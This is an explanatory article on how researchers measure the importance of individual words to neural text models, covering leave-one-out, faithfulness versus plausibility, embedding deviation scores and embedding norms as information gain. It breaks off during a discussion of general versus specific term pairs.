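# Measuring how much individual words matter to a neural text model

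## What does it mean for a word to matter to a text model?

A neural text model is a program that turns text into lists of numbers and computes an output from them, such as a label ("negative review") or a probability for each word that could come next. Token attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to one such output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes the result as one score per input position, with a sign if the method distinguishes positions that raised the prediction from those that lowered it.

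*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) groups the methods for scoring a word's importance into families: deleting or replacing the word and observing the output, taking the gradient of the output, fitting a simpler model around one input, averaging the word's contribution over many subsets of the text, and reading off the attention weights. These methods often give different results, partly because "important" can mean several things.

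### The parts of a text model

A model that scores text for negative sentiment first splits a sentence such as "I hate this film" into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Here, each of the four words is a single token. Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes this matrix as having $|V|$ rows and $d$ columns, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ is the number of values in each token's vector. The row for "film" is its static embedding, a vector that is the same in every sentence.

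An encoder, which is a stack of layers, turns the static embeddings into contextual embeddings. A contextual embedding is the vector the model computes for one occurrence of a word, and it depends on the surrounding text. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the mixing between words happens in attention layers. From the vector at each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions and converts the results into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the usual formula:

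$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and softmax is the function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares of 1. The upshot is a weighted average. Suppose the weights at the position of "film" are 0.05 for "I", 0.60 for "hate", 0.10 for "this" and 0.25 for "film" itself. The layer's output there is

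$$0.05\,v_{\text{I}}+0.60\,v_{\text{hate}}+0.10\,v_{\text{this}}+0.25\,v_{\text{film}}$$

where each $v$ is a value vector. The model adds this result to the vector already at that position and hands the sum to the next layer. (Real models run several such averages side by side, called heads.) After a few layers, the vector at "film" has a good deal of "hate" in it.

The model pools the contextual embeddings into one vector $h$, for instance by averaging them. The output score is the dot product $s=h\cdot w$, where $w$ is a learned vector, and the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns this score into the probability that the sentence is negative. A score of 2.94 gives a probability of 95%.

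The gradient gives, for each number in the embedding of "hate", the rate at which $s$ would change if that number moved very slightly. It has as many entries as the embedding, so researchers generally collapse it into one number per token, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), Li, Chen and colleagues borrowed the idea from image recognition and tried it on "I hate the movie". The word "hate" stood out in all three of their models. Researchers can compute gradients even when the embeddings and encoder are frozen, meaning that training on the task does not update them.

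### Three senses of "important"

In one sense, a word matters to the extent that removing it would change a particular output. Removing "hate" from "I hate this film" would change a competent sentiment model's score a lot, while removing "film" would change it only a little. The size of the effect depends on the sentence, the model and the output as well as the word. For a model that sorts texts by topic, "film" would be decisive and "hate" would hardly matter.

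Informativeness, by contrast, is how much a word helps predict the words around it, whatever the task. Where "film" appears, words such as "director", "cast" and "scene" are more likely to appear nearby. People hate many kinds of things, so "hate" probably narrows down its neighbours less. A measure of informativeness could therefore correctly rank "film" above "hate" without helping to explain why the model called the review negative.

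A word can also matter to a human reader's judgement. A reader asked to mark the evidence for a negative verdict would mark "hate". With a good classifier, the words that readers mark agree with the words that affect the score, but this isn't guaranteed. If professional critics in the training data write "film", amateurs write "movie", and the professionals are harsher, a model could learn that pattern. "Film" would then affect the score even though no reader would mark it.

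A word can change a language model's output even when readers consider it unimportant. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed single words from reasoning that a model had partly written and checked whether the most likely next word changed. In one case, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, while "significant" stayed at 12.1% and became the top choice. This happened partly because the two candidates were close to begin with, but few readers would pick out "and" as important to the reasoning. The researchers also gave annotators 150 words whose removal had changed a prediction but which the model, when asked, had labeled irrelevant. The annotators judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. Because the sample included only words the model had labeled irrelevant, that figure is not an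 estimate for influential words in general.

### Leave-one-out and its cost

The direct way to measure effect is to take the word out and run the model again. Researchers call this leave-one-out, and it is the usual reference for judging other measures. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, slightly simplified, the score of token $i$ in text $x$ is

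$$\alpha_i=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus i})$$

that is, the output score for the full text minus the score with token $i$ absent. Others use the probability in place of the raw score. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, does so and reads the sign in the common way: a positive value means the word supported the prediction, a negative value means it pushed the model away from it, and a value near zero means the prediction did not depend on it. With invented figures, the running example might look like this:

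| Word removed | Text left | Probability of "negative" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | I hate this film | 0.95 | – |
| I | hate this film | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| hate | I this film | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| this | I hate film | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| film | I hate this | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The choice of scale matters more than one might expect. In probabilities, "film" has about 4% of the effect of "hate". In raw scores the two effects are 0.36 and 3.35, so the share is about 11%, because a probability that is already near 1 has little room left to move. (A further worry is that "I this film" is not something people write, so the model's response to it may be erratic.)

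Leave-one-out on a four-word sentence takes five runs of the model, one for the full sentence and one for each word removed. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) call leave-one-out perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance, but they point out that with a long context it can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response it is meant to explain. Measuring the effect of every earlier word on every later word of a generated text takes even more, because the number of runs grows with the square of the length. Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem and added a coarser test, which removes each word of the prompt once and measures the effect on the response as a whole.

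Words sometimes matter as a group, and measuring groups takes even more model runs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the review line "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" flips the score from positive to negative. Methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, although neither is positive on its own and the positive meaning comes from the pair. Covering every combination of $n$ words takes $2^n$ runs, which is 16 for "I hate this film" and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred words. Even sampling the combinations can take many runs. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), a study of how 100 adjectives affect model answers, tried 200 sampled combinations on each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 calls per model for the main experiment alone. Earlier methods for scoring groups handled about 20 inputs,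 while *SPEX* handles roughly 1,000 by exploiting the fact that only a few groups tend to matter much.

Some of the computation in plain leave-one-out can be avoided. Liu and colleagues save about half of it, without changing the result, by storing intermediate values for the text before the removed part. They also score whole paragraphs first and look inside only the highest-scoring ones, or use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Combinations of these methods ran more than 300 times faster but gave approximate results. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs needed to estimate all the leave-one-out values can depend on the acceptable error rather than the length of the text. Their proof assumes, roughly, that the joint effects of groups of words fade quickly as the groups get larger.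 They tested the method on a small model with one billion parameters.

The older approach, which also takes less compute, is to use a proxy that the model already provides. Static embeddings are available before the model runs, and attention weights come from a single forward pass. Gradients for every word take one forward and one backward pass, which together use a constant multiple of the forward pass's compute. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these proxies tracks the effect of removing a word.

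### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Importance scores are faithful if they match what the model relied on, and plausible if they match what a reader would accept as the reason.

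Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show how easily plausibility and faithfulness get mixed up. A system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. So better user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. Neither are human ratings, because if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the computation, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is, and for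 which models, tasks and inputs.

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure. Researchers ask people to mark the words that justify a label, then compute the overlap with the words a method ranks highest. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate-speech detection, uses several variants of this measure. If a reader marks "hate" and a method highlights "hate" and "film", the method has found all of the words the reader marked, but only half of the words it highlighted were marked. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two rates, is 0.67.

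For faithfulness, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, adopted two removal tests. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, and $r$ the highlighted words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from removing the highlighted words, and it should be large for a faithful highlight. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only the highlighted words, and it should be small. The name is misleading, since a low sufficiency means that the words do suffice. Suppose "hate" by itself gets a probability of 0.90 and "film" by itself gets 0.45. Highlighting "hate" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Highlighting "film" gives 0.02 and 0.50, which are both poor scores.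 For a single word, comprehensiveness is the same as leave-one-out on the probability scale.

Both values can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident when the supposed evidence was removed. Negative sufficiency is less strange. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show a positive film review in which the human-marked words, "the greatest family-oriented", score higher alone than within the full sentence, so the remaining words must have lowered the score. They conclude that sufficiency is better understood as a measure of what the rest of the text adds. Sufficiency also varies with the model. Across their tasks, it was positive overall for the encoder BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer encoder.

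A method that highlighted the entire sentence would get a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so a fair comparison needs the same cut-off for every method. DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-ranked words as people mark on average in that dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The averaged version gave these results on film reviews. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the text.

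| Source of the scores | Agreement with human marks (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The three methods rank in one order by agreement with people and in the reverse order by comprehensiveness. This doesn't always happen, since LIME came first in all three columns on a dataset of sentence pairs from the same benchmark. But the reversal is enough to rule out using human agreement as a proxy for faithfulness.

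### Word types and single occurrences

A score can describe a word type, such as "hate" as a vocabulary entry, or a single occurrence, such as "hate" as the second word of a particular sentence. A score computed only from a word's static embedding describes the type, so "hate" gets the same score in "I hate this film" and "I hate to admit how much I enjoyed this film". Leave-one-out scores, gradients and attention weights describe occurrences because they depend on the whole input.

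Averaging a word's scores across sentences gives a single measure of its importance, but its score in a particular sentence can be very different. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Scores were positive when erasing the word made the correct label less likely. They then averaged each word's scores over all test sentences containing it. In their most accurate model, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, "best" averaged 4.9. But it scored −0.80 in a review that said "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" was to lower one's expectations, because erasing it brought the model much closer to the correct, negative label. That is close to the lowest possible score, −1, even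 though the word's average marks it as a strong and useful signal.

A word's average importance depends on the model as well as the word. Li and colleagues found that "disaster" averaged 3.7 in the two-directional network and 0.02 in a plain recurrent network trained on the same reviews.

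## Can importance be read from how far a word's embedding stands out?

The proxy for importance that takes the least computation uses only the embedding matrix. Alongside their gradient maps, Li and colleagues proposed averaging the embeddings of all the words in a sentence and scoring each word by how far its embedding lies from that average. They reasoned that training would make the words that indicate the answer different from the rest, so they would stand out even after many layers.

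### The deviation score

Let $e_{ij}$ be the $j$-th number in the static embedding of word $i$, in a sentence of $N$ words. The measure takes the squared deviation from the average in each dimension:

$$d_{ij}=\left(e_{ij}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}e_{kj}\right)^2$$

Summing $d_{ij}$ over all dimensions gives each word a deviation score, which is the squared distance between the word's embedding and the sentence average. Li and colleagues called the measure "average and variance", which fits because the mean of the deviation scores is the variance of the embeddings within the sentence.

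Here is the running example with invented two-dimensional embeddings. The average of the four is (−0.5, 0.1).

| Word | Embedding | Difference from the average | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.26 |
| hate | (−2, 0) | (−1.5, −0.1) | 2.26 |
| this | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.26 |
| film | (0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.34 |

Suppose the model averages these embeddings directly and $w=(-6,0)$. The output score is 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of "negative", and all of it comes from "hate". The deviation score correctly ranks "hate" highest. But "I" and "this", which have zero vectors and add nothing to the output, still get 0.26 each because "hate" shifts the average away from zero. "Film" scores slightly higher than they do because of a dimension that has zero weight in the classifier. At best, the scores give a ranking, and the ratio between two of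 them has no clear meaning.

Li and colleagues tried the measure on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences in which each of the 215,154 phrases also has its own sentiment label. They used three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and represented each word with an embedding of 60 numbers. The best network correctly classified 87.8% of sentences as positive or negative.

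The evidence for the deviation score was a heat map with one colored cell for each word and dimension. Li and colleagues judged that it emphasized the relevant sentiment words well. They didn't remove the highlighted words to see whether the output changed, so the map is evidence of the score's plausibility but not its faithfulness. The treebank was probably a favorable test case because it labels even single words, so a network can learn from "hate" as a complete text with its own label. The 2016 conference version kept the heat map, but its abstract no longer listed the measure among the methods.

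### Why training separates the words

The idea behind the measure is easiest to check in the same averaging model, where $s=h\cdot w$ and $h$ is the average of the $N$ embeddings in a text. Let $y$ be 1 for a negative review and −1 for a positive one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The usual training loss for such a classifier, the logistic loss, is

$$-\log p=\log(1+e^{-ys})$$

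and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-y(1-p)$. Each embedding enters the average with weight $1/N$, so the derivative of $s$ with respect to any one embedding is $w/N$. Gradient descent moves the embedding against the gradient of the loss, with a step size $\eta$. One occurrence of a word in one review therefore changes its embedding by

$$\Delta e=\eta\,\frac{y(1-p)}{N}\,w$$

Every such push is a multiple of $w$, pointing along $w$ if the review is negative and the opposite way if it is positive. Every word in a review gets the same push, so "film" and "hate" separate only as the pushes from many reviews add up.

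Suppose every review has four words and $p$ is about one half, as it would be early in training. Each occurrence of a word in a negative review then adds $0.125\,\eta w$ to its embedding, and each occurrence in a positive review subtracts the same amount. If "film" occurs 40 times in each kind of review, the changes cancel and it stays near its random starting point, which would explain its stray 0.4. If "hate" occurs 30 times in negative reviews and twice in positive ones, it moves by $3.5\,\eta w$, which is to the left in the example because $w$ points left.

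How far a word's embedding moves depends on the word's frequency as well as its one-sidedness. If "abysmal" occurs three times, always in negative reviews, its embedding moves by $0.375\,\eta w$, about a tenth as far as that of "hate", although "abysmal" is the more reliable sign of a negative review. Words that always occur together get identical updates, even if one of them would be enough for the model. As training goes on, $1-p$ shrinks for reviews the model already classifies correctly, so later updates come mostly from the reviews it gets wrong.

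Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved a version of this result for a model that pools the embeddings with one attention layer. After a single training step, the embedding of token $t$ is its starting value plus

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\alpha_t\,v$$

and an error term. Here $v$ is the output vector, which plays the role of $w$, and $\alpha_t$ is the number of times the token occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones, divided by the number of tokens in the whole dataset. The theorem doesn't promise much at ordinary sizes. The error can be as large as $11\eta/d^{1/4}$ for embeddings with $d$ dimensions, while the shift itself is never more than $\eta/2$, so the bound only guarantees that the shift can exceed the error when $d$ is above about 230,000.

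The experiments by Wu and colleagues are better evidence. They trained one-layer and two-layer attention models to convergence on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. The more one-sidedly a word occurred in positive reviews, the larger the dot product of its embedding with $v$ tended to be, and the dot product shifted in the opposite direction for words typical of negative reviews. They had removed very common words and tokens with fewer than 50 occurrences, so the plots don't show how far those words move. A dot product with the output vector is also a more targeted measure than the distance from a sentence average.

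Later training steps are harder to analyze because the output vector changes too. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, followed the updates of a similar attention model as training approached a minimum of the loss. They found that the dot product of embedding and output vector should keep growing for words found only in positive texts, keep falling for words found only in negative texts, and stay near zero for words spread evenly across both. The argument assumes that every word belongs to one of these groups, that the dataset is balanced and symmetric, and that a scaling factor in the attention layer has a suitable value. They report that their findings also hold on real datasets that break some of these assumptions.

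For the recurrent networks that Li and colleagues used, this derivation is only a guide, because the push on a word depends on its neighbors and its position, so the pushes don't all lie along one vector. The deviation score would still be useful mainly in models like these, where the argument for it is loosest. The derivation is exact in the averaging model, but the score isn't needed there because each word's contribution to $s$ is $w\cdot e_i/N$, which is 3 for "hate" and 0 for the other three words.

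### Where the score goes wrong

In a two-word text, both words always get the same score, because the average lies halfway between their embeddings. In "hate film", for example, both words score 1.04, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

In longer texts, the score favors whatever is in the minority. Take the artificial text "hate hate hate film". The average now lies three quarters of the way toward "hate", so "film" scores 2.34 and each "hate" scores 0.26, a ratio of nine to one. More generally, if a share $q$ of the words have the embedding $a$ and the rest have the embedding $b$, the scores are

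$$(1-q)^2\lVert a-b\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } a, \qquad q^2\lVert a-b\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } b$$

People write phrases like "dreadful, boring, ugly film". Training pushes the three adjectives in the same direction, so their embeddings end up close together and the one for "film" stands out. The score is therefore least reliable in short, emphatic texts, where the writer's opinion is most obvious to a reader.

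A classifier may also have dimensions that it doesn't use. If "film" had started at (0, 3) instead of (0, 0.4), and its pushes had canceled as before, "film" would score 5.31 and "hate" 2.81. The output would still be 3, all of it from "hate". Rare words are especially prone to this, because they get few pushes and keep most of their random starting values.

The score ignores word order and negation. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" give opposite verdicts, but they contain the same words, so they have the same average and each word gets the same score in both. Li and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in how well the method can visualize local composition, the way neighboring words combine into a meaning. Both the preprint and the conference version say "it's clear how well" it can do this, but the sentence appears in a list of shortcomings, so the word "not" is almost certainly missing.

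The networks themselves handled negation better. When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors that the networks computed for short phrases, "not good" and "not nice" were among the negative words. "Not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones, so the network had learned something subtler than reversing the sentiment of the word after "not". A score computed from the static embeddings of "not", "good" and "bad" cannot capture any of this. Because of how it is defined, the score is always the same for both words in a two-word phrase like "not good".

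The derivation predicts that how far an embedding stands out can be a poor guide to importance when words matter only in combination. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, trained a small network on modular addition: given two numbers, add them, add 1 and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $N$. Changing either number changes the answer, so both always matter. But each number appears with every possible answer equally often, so its link to the answer can't set it apart from the other numbers. Early in training, the embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction. Later they spread out into a ring, and the network learned the task.

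The distance between two embeddings reflected which numbers they stood for and had little to do with how much either number mattered. If both inputs are 3, their embeddings are identical and both deviation scores are 0, although replacing either 3 would change the result. A milder version of the problem probably affects "not" in an averaging model. If "not" occurs about equally often in positive and negative reviews, the training updates to its embedding largely cancel.

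Words with several meanings pose a further difficulty. In the preprint, Li and colleagues noted that "sound" in "motown sound" stood out in the heat map, and suggested that the model had mistaken the noun for the adjective meaning "reasonable". They may be right, but the heat map can't show whether the model made that mistake. The noun and the adjective share one static embedding, so if training on the adjective had moved that embedding, the noun would stand out too, even in a network that read the phrase correctly.

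Li and colleagues also stated that the measure works only where the embeddings are parameters learned for the task. Frozen pretrained vectors never receive the pushes described above, so any distance between them comes from their earlier training.

### Scoring the movement itself

If importance shows in how training moves an embedding, one can also record the movement directly. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, did this to stop classifiers from leaning on a few keywords. They split film reviews and scientific abstracts so that the phrases most typical of each class in the training set didn't occur in the test set, and found that classifiers did much worse than on a random split. One of their remedies started from the observation that keywords tend to have larger gradients at their embeddings. During training they kept a running average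 $A$ of the length of each word's gradient, and randomly left the word out of the input with probability

$$1-\sqrt{t/A}$$

where $t$ is a small constant, typically 0.001 or 0.0001. With $t=0.001$, a word with an average of 0.004 drops out half the time, and a word with an average of 0.1 drops out 90% of the time.

Sachan and colleagues report that this improved accuracy on the split without shared keywords. The gain is indirect evidence that the running average finds words the classifier relies on too much. But the running average differs from the distance a word has traveled, because lengths are never negative, so opposite pushes in different training steps don't cancel. In the averaging model above, with one review per step, "film" would receive 80 pushes and "hate" 32, so "film" would rank as more important. Sachan and colleagues' own network takes the maximum over positions instead of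 the average, so a neutral word may well receive much smaller pushes there.

Outside text, *Variance-based Feature Importance in Neural Networks* (de Sá, 2019) assumes that the weights attached to an important input change more during training. The method combines the variance of each of these weights over training with the weight's final value. "Variance" here means variation over time, whereas Li and colleagues meant variation between the words of one sentence. The two ideas are still closely related because, if a network's inputs indicate which word is present, the weights attached to a word's input are its embedding. The method would then score each vocabulary entry by how much its embedding moved during training and by the embedding's final value. Each entry would get one score for the whole model, which no sentence average would distort, but the score would give no information about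 a particular sentence.

A score can also get its information about the task from another part of the model. In *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, Marzban and Crick (2020) froze the word embeddings and trained a convolutional network on IMDB reviews. This kind of network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, along the text. Marzban and Crick scored each word by multiplying the numbers in its embedding by the corresponding filter weights and adding up the absolute values of the products.

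Unlike Li and colleagues, they then tested the ranking by removing words. They kept only the top 5% of the vocabulary, trained a new model from scratch, and got about the same accuracy as with all 23,363 words. Test accuracy was about 20% higher than with a random 5%. This shows that the top words carry enough information to learn the task, but not that the original network relied on them. The random comparison is also weak, because most words in any vocabulary are rare, so a random 5% would leave many reviews nearly empty.

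Marzban and Crick's score also depends on more than what the filters have learned. It adds absolute values, so products with opposite signs can't cancel, and doubling every number in a word's embedding doubles the word's score. A word could therefore rank high partly because its pretrained vector was long.

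## What does the length of a pretrained word embedding measure?

A score like Marzban and Crick's grows with the length of a word's pretrained vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, found that proper nouns have longer static embeddings than function words such as "the" and "of", provided that the words are common enough.

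They used word2vec, a program that learns an embedding for each word by predicting which words occur near it, and trained it on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. "The" occurred 257,866 times and its vector had a length of 1.49. "June" occurred 73 times and its vector had a length of 5.95. The months are useful to compare because these abstracts mention them almost only to date a conference or school. The exception is "may", which is usually a verb. It occurred 2,229 times, far more often than any other month, and its vector had a length of only 2.23.

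Schakel and Wilson's explanation is that each occurrence of a word pushes its vector in a direction that depends on the context. Pushes from similar contexts add up, while pushes from unrelated contexts largely cancel, as they did for "film" in the averaging model. Here the pushes come from neighboring words rather than class labels.

A word can have a long vector without being central to the texts. The words with the longest vectors in the collection were "school", "june" and "conference". The vector for "theory", the most common content word, was shorter, with a length of 1.90.

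Length also depends on frequency. The rarest month, with 11 occurrences, had a length of 3.83, although its contexts were much like those of "june". To separate the effects of frequency and context, Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, inserted made-up words into a Wikipedia corpus of 482 million words. In one experiment they replaced a real word with a series of made-up ones, the first taking about half of its occurrences, the next a quarter, and so on. These words shared the same contexts, and the more frequent ones got longer vectors. In the other experiment, seven made-up words had the same frequency, but the share of occurrences scattered at random through the corpus rose from none for the first word to all for the last. Words with a larger random share had shorter vectors. The word placed entirely at random had no meaning but still had a length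 of about 2.5.

Many models add or average word vectors. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) points out that a vector's length then acts as the word's weight. Suppose the vectors of "the" and "june" have the lengths given above and are at right angles. Their average is 14 degrees from "june" and 76 degrees from "the", so it is nearly a vector for "june" alone.

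### From neighboring words to squared length

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, worked out what length should measure in theory. Let $p(w')$ be the share of word $w'$ in the whole corpus, and $p(w'\mid w)$ its share among the words near $w$. The information gain of $w$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_{w'}p(w'\mid w)\log\frac{p(w'\mid w)}{p(w')}$$

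It is zero if the neighbors of $w$ are a representative sample of the corpus, and it grows as they become less representative. A toy example is a corpus in which only three words can be neighbors.

| | "the" | "people" | "cast" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Near "film" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.353 |
| Near "hate" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

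Seeing "film" makes "cast" four times as likely, while seeing "hate" changes very little.

The theory applies to one way of training word2vec, called skip-gram with negative sampling. Each word gets a word embedding $u_w$, which is the vector people normally use, and a context embedding $v_w$ for its role as a neighbor. For every real pair of neighbors, the program draws $\nu$ decoys from a fixed distribution $q$ that favors common words. It then adjusts the vectors so that the formula on the right gives the probability that a candidate $w'$ is a real neighbor of $w$:

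$$\frac{p(w'\mid w)}{p(w'\mid w)+\nu q(w')}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_w\cdot v_{w'}}}$$

The left side is the true probability, so the two sides are equal only if training has succeeded perfectly. Rearranging gives

$$p(w'\mid w)=\nu\,q(w')\,e^{u_w\cdot v_{w'}}$$

This is a special case of what statisticians call an exponential family:

$$p(w'\mid u)=q(w')\,e^{u\cdot v_{w'}-\psi(u)}$$

where $\psi(u)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every point $u$ in the embedding space now corresponds to a distribution over neighbors. Oyama and colleagues assume that some point $u_0$ corresponds to the distribution of the whole corpus. The information gain of a word is then the divergence between the distributions at $u_w$ and at $u_0$.

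A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two points coincide. Its slope there must therefore be zero too, and the leading term for nearby points is quadratic:

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)\approx(u_w-u_0)^\top G\,(u_w-u_0)$$

Here $G$ is the covariance matrix of the context embeddings, with each word weighted by its frequency. $G$ gives more weight to directions in which the context embeddings vary more, because a step in those directions changes the neighbor distribution more.

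Training doesn't produce $u_0$. Oyama and colleagues replace it with $\bar u$, the frequency-weighted average of all word embeddings, and argue that the error is negligible in high dimensions if the entries of the vectors behave like independent random numbers. Subtracting $\bar u$ centers the embedding, and multiplying by the square root of $G$, a step similar to what statisticians call whitening, turns the quadratic expression into an ordinary squared length:

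$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)\approx\lVert\tilde u_w\rVert^2,\qquad \tilde u_w=G^{1/2}(u_w-\bar u)$$

The approximation is accurate only for small departures from the corpus distribution. Suppose embeddings have one dimension and there are two equally common context words, with context embeddings 1 and −1. Then $G=1$ and $u_0=0$. For a word with embedding 0.2, twice the information gain is 0.039 and the squared length is 0.040. For a word with embedding 2, twice the information gain is 1.21 and the squared length is 4. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that the relation holds for words with very distinctive neighbors, so it has to be tested experimentally for them.

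### How well the relation holds

Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional embeddings on text8, a 17-million-token sample of English, and computed each word's information gain from its neighbors within ten words on either side. The lowest values were 0.04, for "the", "in" and "and". The highest values among words with at least ten occurrences were 11.31 for "rajonas" (a Lithuanian word for a district) and 10.31 for "dicrostonyx" (a genus of lemmings).

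The raw squared length, without centering or whitening, was nearly proportional to information gain. A straight line fitted to the 1,820 words with more than 1,000 occurrences explained 83% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.831$). The negative logarithm of a word's frequency had an $R^2$ of only about 0.4, so length doesn't just reflect frequency. The theory also predicts a slope of 1 between twice the information gain and the transformed squared length. Oyama and colleagues measured a slope of 1.384, or 0.909 when they estimated $u_0$ from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and".

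The relation held again on a Wikipedia corpus of 2.4 billion tokens after 100 passes through the text. After ten passes it did not hold, because words with fewer than about 100 occurrences had vectors that were too short. Oyama and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, which may also explain why length in the physics abstracts rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and fell only after that. Most people download embeddings, which are often trained with few passes. Two such sets, trained for two and five passes, did show the relation, but Oyama and colleagues checked only words with at least 10,000 occurrences, so length may be unreliable for rare words in downloaded embeddings.

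The training method matters even more. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, compare skip-gram with models whose training loss uses an ordinary softmax over the vocabulary, as most language models do. In those models, and in an older theory that treats text as a random walk through topics, frequent words get the longer vectors, so "the" would outweigh "isotropy". Their remedy is to center and whiten the embeddings using averages that weight each word by its frequency. When they tried this on the 500 most frequent words in GloVe, another widely used set of static embeddings, the informative words ended up with longer vectors. Whitening without the frequency weights had no such effect. (Oyama and colleagues also extend the theorem to contextual embeddings, where the fit is looser.)

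### Correcting for frequency

Rare words get high information gain partly because of sampling error. In a corpus with 1,000 equally common words, a word that occurs ten times with 20 neighbors each time has 200 neighbors in total, so at least 800 words never appear near it. Its measured information gain is therefore at least $\log 5\approx1.6$, even if it occurs at random and its true information gain is zero. For a word with 10,000 occurrences, the same error would be about 0.0025.

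Oyama and colleagues demonstrated this by shuffling text8. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys all real connections between neighbors, yet rare words still scored very high. To correct for this, they averaged each word's information gain over ten shuffled copies of the corpus and subtracted the result from the original value. Retraining embeddings on every shuffled copy would take too much computation, so for length they used a shortcut. They grouped words of similar frequency, found the squared length that only 3% of the group fell below, and subtracted it from each word's squared length. This in effect assumes that the least distinctive words at each frequency carry no information. Rare words probably are more informative on the whole, so the shortcut also removes some real differences.

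They tested the correction by using the scores to separate 10,561 proper nouns from 4,771 verbs. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen proper noun scores higher than a randomly chosen verb. The correction raised AUC from 0.656 to 0.842 for squared length and from 0.651 to 0.826 for information gain. For proper nouns versus adjectives, it raised the AUC of squared length from 0.626 to 0.728. Because the corpus has no capital letters, some of the supposed proper nouns were words like "storm", "sale" and "comfort", so the true separation may be better than these figures.

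The results are weaker on a test with pairs of general and specific terms, such as "cat" and "munchkin" (a breed of cat). Oyama and colleagues predicted that the general term would have the lower score because it should be less informative. They divided the pairs by which term was more frequent and averaged the accuracy over four datasets.

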